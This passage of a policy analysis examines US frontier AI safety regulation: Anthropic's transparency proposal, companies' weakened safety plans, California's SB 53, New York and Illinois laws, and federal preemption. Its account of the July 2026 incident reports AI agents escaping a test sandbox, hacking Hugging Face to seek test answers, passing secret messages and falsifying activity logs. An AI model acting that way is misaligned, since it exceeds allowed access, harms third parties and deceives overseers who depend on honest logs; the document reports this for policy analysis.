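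Surprisingly, the July 2025 framework does not require companies to report critical safety incidents, which would provide evidence about real dangers. Amodei includes such reporting in his 2026 account of what transparency was meant to cover. Under the framework, a company would have had to publish the results of its pre-release tests, but not what went wrong after release.

### What companies already published

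Anthropic modelled the proposal on its own Responsible Scaling Policy and similar plans from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of such plans in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish plans, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published them. The table shows the risks that each plan covers, according to METR, except for a few such as manipulation and discrimination.

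| Company | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | AI autonomy or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | All four | Yes | Automated AI research |
| Anthropic | All four | Yes | Automated AI research |
| Cohere | None listed | Malware | None listed |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | None listed |
| Google DeepMind | All four | Yes | Misalignment, automated AI research |
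| Magic | Biological | Yes | Self-replication, automated AI research |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Yes | None listed |
| Microsoft | All four | Yes | Advanced autonomy |
| Naver | Biochemical | None listed | Loss of control |
| Nvidia | All four | Yes | None listed |
| OpenAI | Chemical and biological | Yes | AI self-improvement |
| xAI | All four | Yes | Loss of control |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that made the Seoul promise and had not published a plan: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a plan for AI that runs on its devices. Most of the six are based outside the United States, where an American attorney general would have trouble enforcing a federal law. Such a law would therefore have led few more companies to publish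 plans, and would mainly have changed what the leading American developers had to include in theirs.

Some of those differences would have required changes to the plans. Meta's would have needed a section on models that act against their developers' intentions, and both Meta's and OpenAI's would have needed to cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies would also have had to name someone responsible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve plans against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Companies would have had to describe their whistleblowing procedures too. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, found that four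 of six major companies had not.

Ten of the twelve voluntary plans listed cyberattacks as a separate risk, but Anthropic's proposal left them out of its definition of catastrophic risk. A company could therefore have dropped its cyberattack tests without breaching the proposed minimum. Less than a year later, the danger of cyberattacks persuaded Amodei to ask for stronger rules.

### The company writes its own plan

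The proposal's central weakness is that each company decides what to promise. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the California law that took a similar approach, but most of the criticism applies here too. ARI argued that a company could declare, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". This slightly overstates the problem with Anthropic's proposal, which would require the plan to describe some tests and mitigations, but one easy test and a weak filter might be enough to comply.

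Vagueness appears to be a bigger problem in companies' actual plans than open refusal. METR found that nine of the twelve plans included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development. However, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who would decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

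Those scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. Anthropic could fairly object that nobody knows how to write a safety plan for AI that meets the nuclear industry's standards. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting practices that a competitor already uses.

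A law that holds companies to their promises could make this worse. After one encounter with the attorney general, Larkfield's lawyers would advise it to replace "three weeks" with "as appropriate". A precise promise creates legal risk that a vague one mostly avoids, so the companies most willing to be specific would be the most exposed. Criticism from journalists and researchers gives companies some reason to avoid vague plans, but a company can survive a good deal of criticism.

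### Changing the plan

A law can also require a company to publish a plan without requiring it to keep that plan. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company would have to explain how it could modify its plan, but would then be free to do so. ARI made the same complaint about California's law, saying a company could discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy.

Companies often revise their safety plans. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in a way that mattered, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments.

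Zhu then checked whether each company's own account of a revision disclosed the changes. For 64% of the changes, the account either left the change out or mentioned only the general area without saying what had changed. For 30%, it didn't mention even the general area. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI research accelerating to about twice its 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

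Anthropic wanted a law to prevent companies from quietly weakening their safety plans, which makes its own revision of February 2026 awkward. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which Anthropic's account failed to identify 58 on the strict standard and 27 on the generous one. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but did not mention that it had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, which is better than its competitors have done, but it did not publish one for this revision, its largest.

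These figures call for some caution because Zhu used Claude models for both the first round of classification and the reliability checks, and no second person classified the changes independently. The models' classifications often differed on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. They were much more consistent on whether a commitment had weakened, so the finding that most changes weakened commitments is more reliable.

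Zhu also compares revisions made before and after California's law took effect in January 2026. Companies failed to identify 60% of the changes on the strict standard in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% in the five revisions afterwards. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. With so few revisions, neither difference means much, and there is no sign yet that the law made companies more open about their changes or quicker to weaken their commitments.

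As an easy remedy, Zhu proposes making companies list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The five-year record that Anthropic proposed would help an investigator check such a list. Companies had replaced nine files with altered text without changing the version number, and an outsider who had not saved the originals might never have noticed.

### Who would check

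Under the 2025 framework, the attorney general would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and luck to learn that a certificate was false. An employee is often the best source, but must know about the lie, recognise that it is illegal and be willing to risk a career. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from the history of tobacco that "transparency alone is insufficient", because companies can distort evidence even when some of it is public. They wanted independent experts to verify companies' claims, and legal protection for researchers whom a company might otherwise ban from its systems.

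Outside testers would also find problems that an honest company misses, because a developer can disclose only what it knows and may not have thought of the right test.

The duties to have a plan and publish a system card apply when a company deploys a model, but the framework does not define deployment. If it means release to customers, a company would not have to publish anything about models it used only internally. The SAFE AI Act would close this gap. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that developers should disclose what such models can do, how they use them, what safeguards they apply and who oversees them. Some of this would have to go to regulators privately.

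### Anthropic's reply, and its later view

Anthropic had anticipated the complaint that it was not proposing any minimum level of safety. It argued that methods for testing models become outdated "within months", so rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive". It wanted the requirements to start light and become firmer as companies and governments agreed on what worked. In the meantime, it said, publication would let people tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones.

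This argument may work against fixed tests, but it is weak against requiring someone independent to check whether Larkfield gave its biologists three weeks. That check would not become outdated, and it doesn't depend on a settled science of AI risk. Anthropic could have asked for an outside audit in 2025 without asking the government to define a safe model.

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for outside evaluation and a power to block releases. "Self-assessment is not enough," the company wrote, and Amodei said it was "time to go beyond transparency". He presented this as the stage always meant to follow disclosure, but outside evaluation also addressed objections critics had made in 2025, when the risks were less clear.

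Anthropic's new framework would still require publication, in the form of a risk report at least every six months. The report would need enough public information for a reader to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. The 2025 proposal set no such standard of quality, so a company could have complied by publishing a system card that gave outsiders very little information.

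## How the publication duty became state law

Congress did not act on Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, but California enacted a similar publication duty that September. New York followed in December and Illinois in mid-2026. Supporting regulation in general is easy, so companies' behavior while these bills were pending is some of the best evidence of what they would accept.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

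Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, first tried in 2024 with a much tougher bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, a way to shut a model down completely, and an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, fines for causing harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat offence.

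OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. Eight members of Congress from California also wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", the San Francisco news site Mission Local later reported. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics called the bill's shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he commissioned the study that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and others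 check their claims. State legislators elsewhere were moving the same way. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the bills that followed SB 1047 emphasised transparency more and liability less.

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. On 9 July 2025, two days after Anthropic published its federal proposal, he expanded it into a transparency bill for the largest developers and credited the governor's working group for the new provisions. The Assembly committee passed it by 10 votes to 0, but Wiener then had to narrow it to satisfy opponents. The amendments removed annual independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and made risk assessments of models that companies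 use internally confidential. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. That objection applies at least as well to SB 53, which has the same limit and exempts developers with modest revenue from most of its requirements. The main change was that the state required less of the companies it covered. SB 53 dropped the audits, leaving much less of the verification that "trust but verify" calls for.

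### What the statute requires

The law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

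Spending does not count toward the threshold for having to publish a safety plan, so Larkfield AI, the invented company with $400 million in revenue and a $1.5 billion research budget, would not have to publish one. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for the quality of these approaches. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, although it need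 not list every commitment it has weakened.

The framework must address catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

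A large developer that releases a new model must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to OES can be very short. OES asks for the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

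The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees keep their existing right under California law to report violations.

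Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company like Larkfield would face none for failing to report an incident.

| Subject | Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | SB 53 | Effect of the law |
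|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must publish | Must publish | Same |
| Report at release | System card | Transparency report, which can be a system card | Same |
| False statements about compliance | Prohibited | Prohibited, except for reasonable statements made in good faith | Nearly the same |
| Breaking the framework | Unlawful if the company lies about it | Unlawful in itself | Adds |
| Cyberattacks | Not among the catastrophic risks | Included | Adds |
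| Internal use of models | No specific duty | Framework must cover it; confidential summaries to the state | Adds |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Adds |
| Named responsible officer | Required | Not required | Leaves out |
| Public certificate of compliance | Required | Not required | Leaves out |
| Time to correct a violation | 30 days | None | Leaves out |

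The duty to follow the framework is probably the most important addition. If Larkfield earned enough to count as a large developer and promised three weeks of testing in its framework, it would break the law by testing for only four days, even if it never claimed to have tested for longer.

### How the companies acted in California

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. In its letter to the Assembly committee, the company said that federal law would be better but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that companies might drop their voluntary practices without a legal requirement, as it had when calling for a federal law.

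Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the final amendments, when the bill no longer included audits. The law would also mostly formalise what Anthropic already did, as the company pointed out. Still, Anthropic accepted incident reports and summaries of internal use, which went beyond its own July proposal.

OpenAI's head of global affairs sent Newsom a different proposal on 11 August. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it intended to sign the code and was already working with CAISI. Lehane repeated the company's March argument that state rules helped China, and he warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA)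 for AI innovation", a reference to a state law often blamed for delaying construction.

Lehane had a good point about expertise, since a federal agency can test a model against classified information and a state cannot. But his proposal would have counted signing an agreement with CAISI as compliance, and such an agreement would not necessarily give the public any of the information that SB 53 requires. California granted a small part of the request by letting OES accept federal rules on incident reporting, though not the European code, in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rules also breaks state law.

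The letter did not name SB 53 or oppose it outright, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill.

Google, Meta and OpenAI do not appear in the committee's list of supporters and opponents. Most of the public opposition came from trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, among others, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. An association's letter is weaker evidence of a company's position than the company's own letter, because members can disagree. A company can also benefit from an association's opposition without its chief executive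 going on record against the bill.

Citing DeepSeek, the three associations wrote that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size, because a small company could build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues had made the same point. The criticism is fair, but odd coming from the bill's opponents just after Wiener had raised the revenue threshold to meet opposition concerns. The associations also wanted at least 60 days to correct violations and objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". Their objection to the fine was overstated, because $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on severity.

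### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Alex Bores, a Democrat, was its author in the Assembly. The bill required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also required reasonable safeguards and, as ARI stressed, barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Developers would not have needed permission to release a model, but the state could have sued a developer that released a dangerous one, even if the developer had followed its own weak plan.

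Technology trade associations opposed the bill, and a political committee funded by AI investors began a campaign against Bores while Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign it. Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but kept the 72-hour deadline.

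Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. Most of it follows the two earlier state laws, but it also requires large developers to undergo independent audits, which advocates had failed to keep in either of those laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California's legislators had thought audits would be premature before 2030, and then dropped them altogether. Less than a year later, Illinois's legislators thought the market for auditors was ready, or at least that a legal requirement would help create one.

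OpenAI endorsed the three states' shared approach and called it "reverse federalism", meaning that states would build a national standard by copying one another. This was a big change from its 2025 warnings about state regulation, although its main complaint then had been inconsistency, and a company can fairly easily comply with three nearly identical laws. KPMG (2026) also thought the laws could become a de facto national standard, but warned that federal action might override them.

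Because all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, any incident that the definition misses can go unreported in all three states.

### Compliance since January 2026

Anthropic published its framework for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, before any other major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic kept it separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company described as a voluntary statement of what best practice should be.

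The separation probably matters a good deal, because SB 53's penalties for broken commitments and its duty to justify changes apply to the framework a company publishes under the law. A company can put its minimum commitments in that framework and its more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy, which it can revise much as before. The law may therefore not prevent a company from quietly abandoning commitments that appear only in the voluntary policy.

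The law does address violations of a developer's own published safety policy, which used to carry no penalty. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and violated it almost immediately by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. After 1 January 2026, a large developer that did the same could face a fine.

The first public accusation of this sort came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, and the dispute was partly about what the framework meant. When Fortune (2026) asked about the case, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, an outside group had identified a possible violation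 by comparing the company's plan with its account of a release, which is roughly how publication is supposed to work.

A much larger test came in July. OpenAI had switched off the usual safety filters on some of its models to measure how well they could hack. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped from their closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to OpenAI's test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later.

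At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an OES official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm: an injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model, an injury or death from loss of control, or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each condition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the law arguably did not apply. They thought greater catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet.

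KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* went further, saying the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems too strong, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI was testing hacking. Arnold and Llerena also wrote before anyone outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. These findings make the deception condition look much easier to satisfy, and the case for a duty to report is stronger than it was in July.

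Even so, Arnold and Llerena are right that the definition makes little sense. Before it has to report an incident, a developer must decide whether the incident involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe, but officials may need the report to answer those questions. They suggest that theft of a model or loss of control should trigger a report even if nobody is hurt. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breakouts shortly after OpenAI did, and none of these incidents triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

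Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Its cybersecurity and audit requirements would at least have given the state more ways to examine OpenAI's preparations. An auditor might not have found the software flaw, but could have asked what the company did after it first noticed irregular activity in May. METR and Redwood could not answer that question because OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

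On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards. The company had recently adopted costly protections of this kind, so the change would also impose similar costs on its competitors. But it would address a gap in the statute, which requires developers to describe how they manage internal risks without setting any minimum.

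Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack, and in late September he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Bonta could have a case even if OpenAI had no duty to report, because the company would have committed a violation if its published framework promised specific controls on internal use and it failed to apply them. He appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

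Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance is hard to judge partly because the most informative documents produced under the law, which are incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks, are exempt from California's public records law. The public gets safety frameworks and system cards, which the leading companies were mostly publishing already. Zhu's study of revised safety plans found no sign that companies had become more open about their changes. Most of what outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack came from Hugging Face itself, OpenAI's voluntary statements and the investigators OpenAI let in.

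*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, defends the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It also concludes that the state needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. Starting in January 2027, OES will publish annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The first summary may leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026, the Hugging Face attack, because OES decided that OpenAI did not have to report it.

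## Federal law in place of state AI laws

Six months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal legislation that could have exempted them from state laws like it. Republicans in Congress tried and failed twice in 2025 to override state AI laws, and President Trump then turned to an executive order. Congress still had not passed a law preempting state AI laws at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

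### How preemption works

The US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can say in a statute that it overrides state law, which lawyers call express preemption. Courts can also decide that a statute overrides state law by implication. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), they do so when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room to regulate, when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

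Implied preemption offers AI developers little, because there is hardly any federal law on AI development for a state law to conflict with. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its March 2025 submission that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress". A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that federal agencies can sometimes do so by regulation, but generally only where Congress has given them authority over the subject.

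How much authority the states lose depends on how Congress writes the statute. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. If Congress set a 30-day deadline, it could make this the only rule, replacing both state deadlines. It could instead make it a minimum standard, an approach called floor preemption, and New York and California would keep their stricter deadlines while the 30 days applied everywhere else. Congress could also bar states from regulating AI without setting a deadline of its own, and developers would then not have to report anything.

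Politicians tend to call all of these a "national framework". Bullock, who writes for the legal research group LawAI, considers the phrase a euphemism. Passing federal AI policy is much more popular than stopping states from making their own, so people who mainly want to stop the states have reason to talk about a framework.

### What OpenAI and Google requested

OpenAI's submission, which Lehane signed, proposed that companies give the federal government information and access in return for relief from the "781 and counting" AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. The protection it described was much narrower than this number suggests. Companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership would receive liability protections, including preemption of state rules "that focus on frontier model security". The only example Lehane gave was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed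 six months earlier.

The 781 bills cover every aspect of AI, and most bills introduced in a state legislature never become law. Even if Congress had granted the whole request, this would not have affected most of those bills.

Joining the partnership would also have exempted a company from state frontier safety laws, which would still have applied to companies that stayed out. Members would have had no federal safety duties in place of the state ones except those they agreed to, so for them the proposal was closer to barring state rules than to replacing them.

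Google asked the federal government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". This would have covered every developer, without requiring any of them to join a program. Google also wanted a national framework for frontier models, so its request was closer to replacing state rules than to simply removing them, although it hoped the federal rules would be light.

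Altman made a similar argument at the Senate hearing in May. When Ted Cruz raised the idea of a moratorium, Altman replied that he found it very hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

### Is the case for one rule a good one?

A developer usually trains one model and sells it nationwide, so it can't easily make a separate version for each state. The lawyer Oliver Roberts warned in *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) that developers could face 50 different safety standards, reporting requirements and agencies. He also thought California, where most of the leading developers are based, could end up setting AI policy for the whole country. This is a problem even if California's laws are good, because people in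 other states can't vote there.

Colorado provides the best evidence that a state can regulate AI badly. In 2024 it passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, with long documentation requirements for the companies that build and use them. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but later supported federal preemption of state AI laws to get rid of it. Bullock, who is sceptical of most arguments for preemption, calls it "a pretty bad law".

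But Colorado's law covered how organisations use AI in decisions about people, whereas OpenAI wanted relief from laws on frontier model security. Those laws have not conflicted as feared, because California, New York and Illinois have passed similar ones, which apply mainly to a handful of very large companies. OpenAI could not have known in March 2025 that the states would copy one another, and the next state may not follow them. Still, the cost argument has so far been weakest for the laws that OpenAI asked Congress to override.

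The objection to a patchwork of state laws is also an argument for a single federal rule, which could be strict. If Congress adopted California's SB 1047 nationally, companies would no longer face a patchwork, but OpenAI would presumably object.

OpenAI's other main argument is that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, which is surely true. California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court in San Francisco, but a Chinese company that puts a model online for anyone to download may have no staff or assets in the state.

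A federal regulator would have much the same difficulty, though, so the argument counts against nearly any American AI law. The federal government has some tools that states lack, such as trade restrictions, which is a reason to want a federal law that also covers foreign models. OpenAI's plan put no duties on the developers of those models.

The argument about competition with China is also much stronger against some state laws than others. A company that must publish a safety plan it already has loses very little to a Chinese rival. It could lose a good deal more if it had to hold back a model, which SB 1047 might sometimes have required. Neither company's request distinguished between these kinds of laws.

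### The ten-year moratorium

The House of Representatives soon went much further than either company had asked. On 22 May 2025 it passed Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a package of tax and spending measures, by 215 votes to 214. The bill would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Sullivan (2025), in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*, found this moratorium in a section about modernising the federal government's computer systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) describes the exceptions as narrow. They included measures that promote innovation and laws that apply generally, not just to AI.

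OpenAI and Google had asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The moratorium would also have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI in hiring or on faked videos of real people, and it contained no federal rules to replace them.

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the provision the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported it. The investor Marc Andreessen and the defence technology founders Palmer Luckey of Anduril and Joe Lonsdale of Palantir also supported it, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*.

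#### Amodei's article in The New York Times

Amodei published his objection to the moratorium on 5 June, the day the Senate Commerce Committee released its own version. He called the motives for the moratorium "understandable" and agreed that inconsistent state laws could be burdensome. But he thought a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument", since AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. He wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would give the country "the worst of both worlds", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*.

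He proposed a national transparency standard instead, which Anthropic worked out in detail a month later. In the meantime, states could pass narrow transparency laws, which the national standard could later supersede.

Amodei opposed preempting state laws before there was a federal rule, but he did not oppose preemption itself. That order is reasonable, but it would have had a drawback he did not discuss. Anthropic's detailed version of a federal rule left out incident reports and outside audits. Had Congress passed it in 2025 and overridden state laws on the same subject, California might never have required incident reports, and Illinois might never have required audits.

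Critics on the right thought Amodei was asking for too much. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that regulation would protect Anthropic from competition. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote that the leading state proposals contained audits, liability and even criminal penalties, so the real choice was between those proposals and a federal rule limited to transparency. Chilson was right that states would want more than transparency, but the moratorium did not include a federal transparency rule, so senators did not have that choice. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also disliked Amodei's support for state laws, but thought national transparency regulation was "absolutely the way to go".

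#### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

Republicans were using a procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority. Under this procedure, the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have broken this rule, so Cruz's moratorium instead required states to pause their AI laws to remain eligible for additional federal broadband funding. Later drafts limited the condition to states that took a share of a new $500 million fund.

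The Senate's rules expert accepted this, but many Republicans outside Washington did not. State legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. Megan Garcia, who has sued a chatbot company over the death of her 14-year-old son, wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

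Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, changed sides twice. She first opposed the pause, partly because of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bars people from using AI to imitate musicians' voices without their consent. On the last weekend of June she agreed on a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted some laws, including the ELVIS Act and laws that protect children online. Cruz said Trump called it "a terrific agreement".

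By Monday night Blackburn had dropped the deal, citing "problems with the language", and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to delete the whole provision. Critics had noticed that a state law could lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, which might have left the exemptions with little effect. Blackburn also told the Senate that states had protected children and performers while Congress had passed nothing.

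After four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted to remove the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep it. Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents of the moratorium valued their own states' AI laws and worried about losing broadband grants.

The margin makes the defeat look more decisive than it was. Cruz believed the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, thought it might have survived a vote held only hours earlier. Once the deal collapsed, Republicans had little reason to vote for a measure that was going to fail. The vote is good evidence that senators would not defend a ten-year ban with no federal rules, but weak evidence of how many would accept a shorter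 or narrower one.

Cantwell saw the result as a chance to write a federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for AI, promised to keep working for preemption.

### The second attempt, and the executive order

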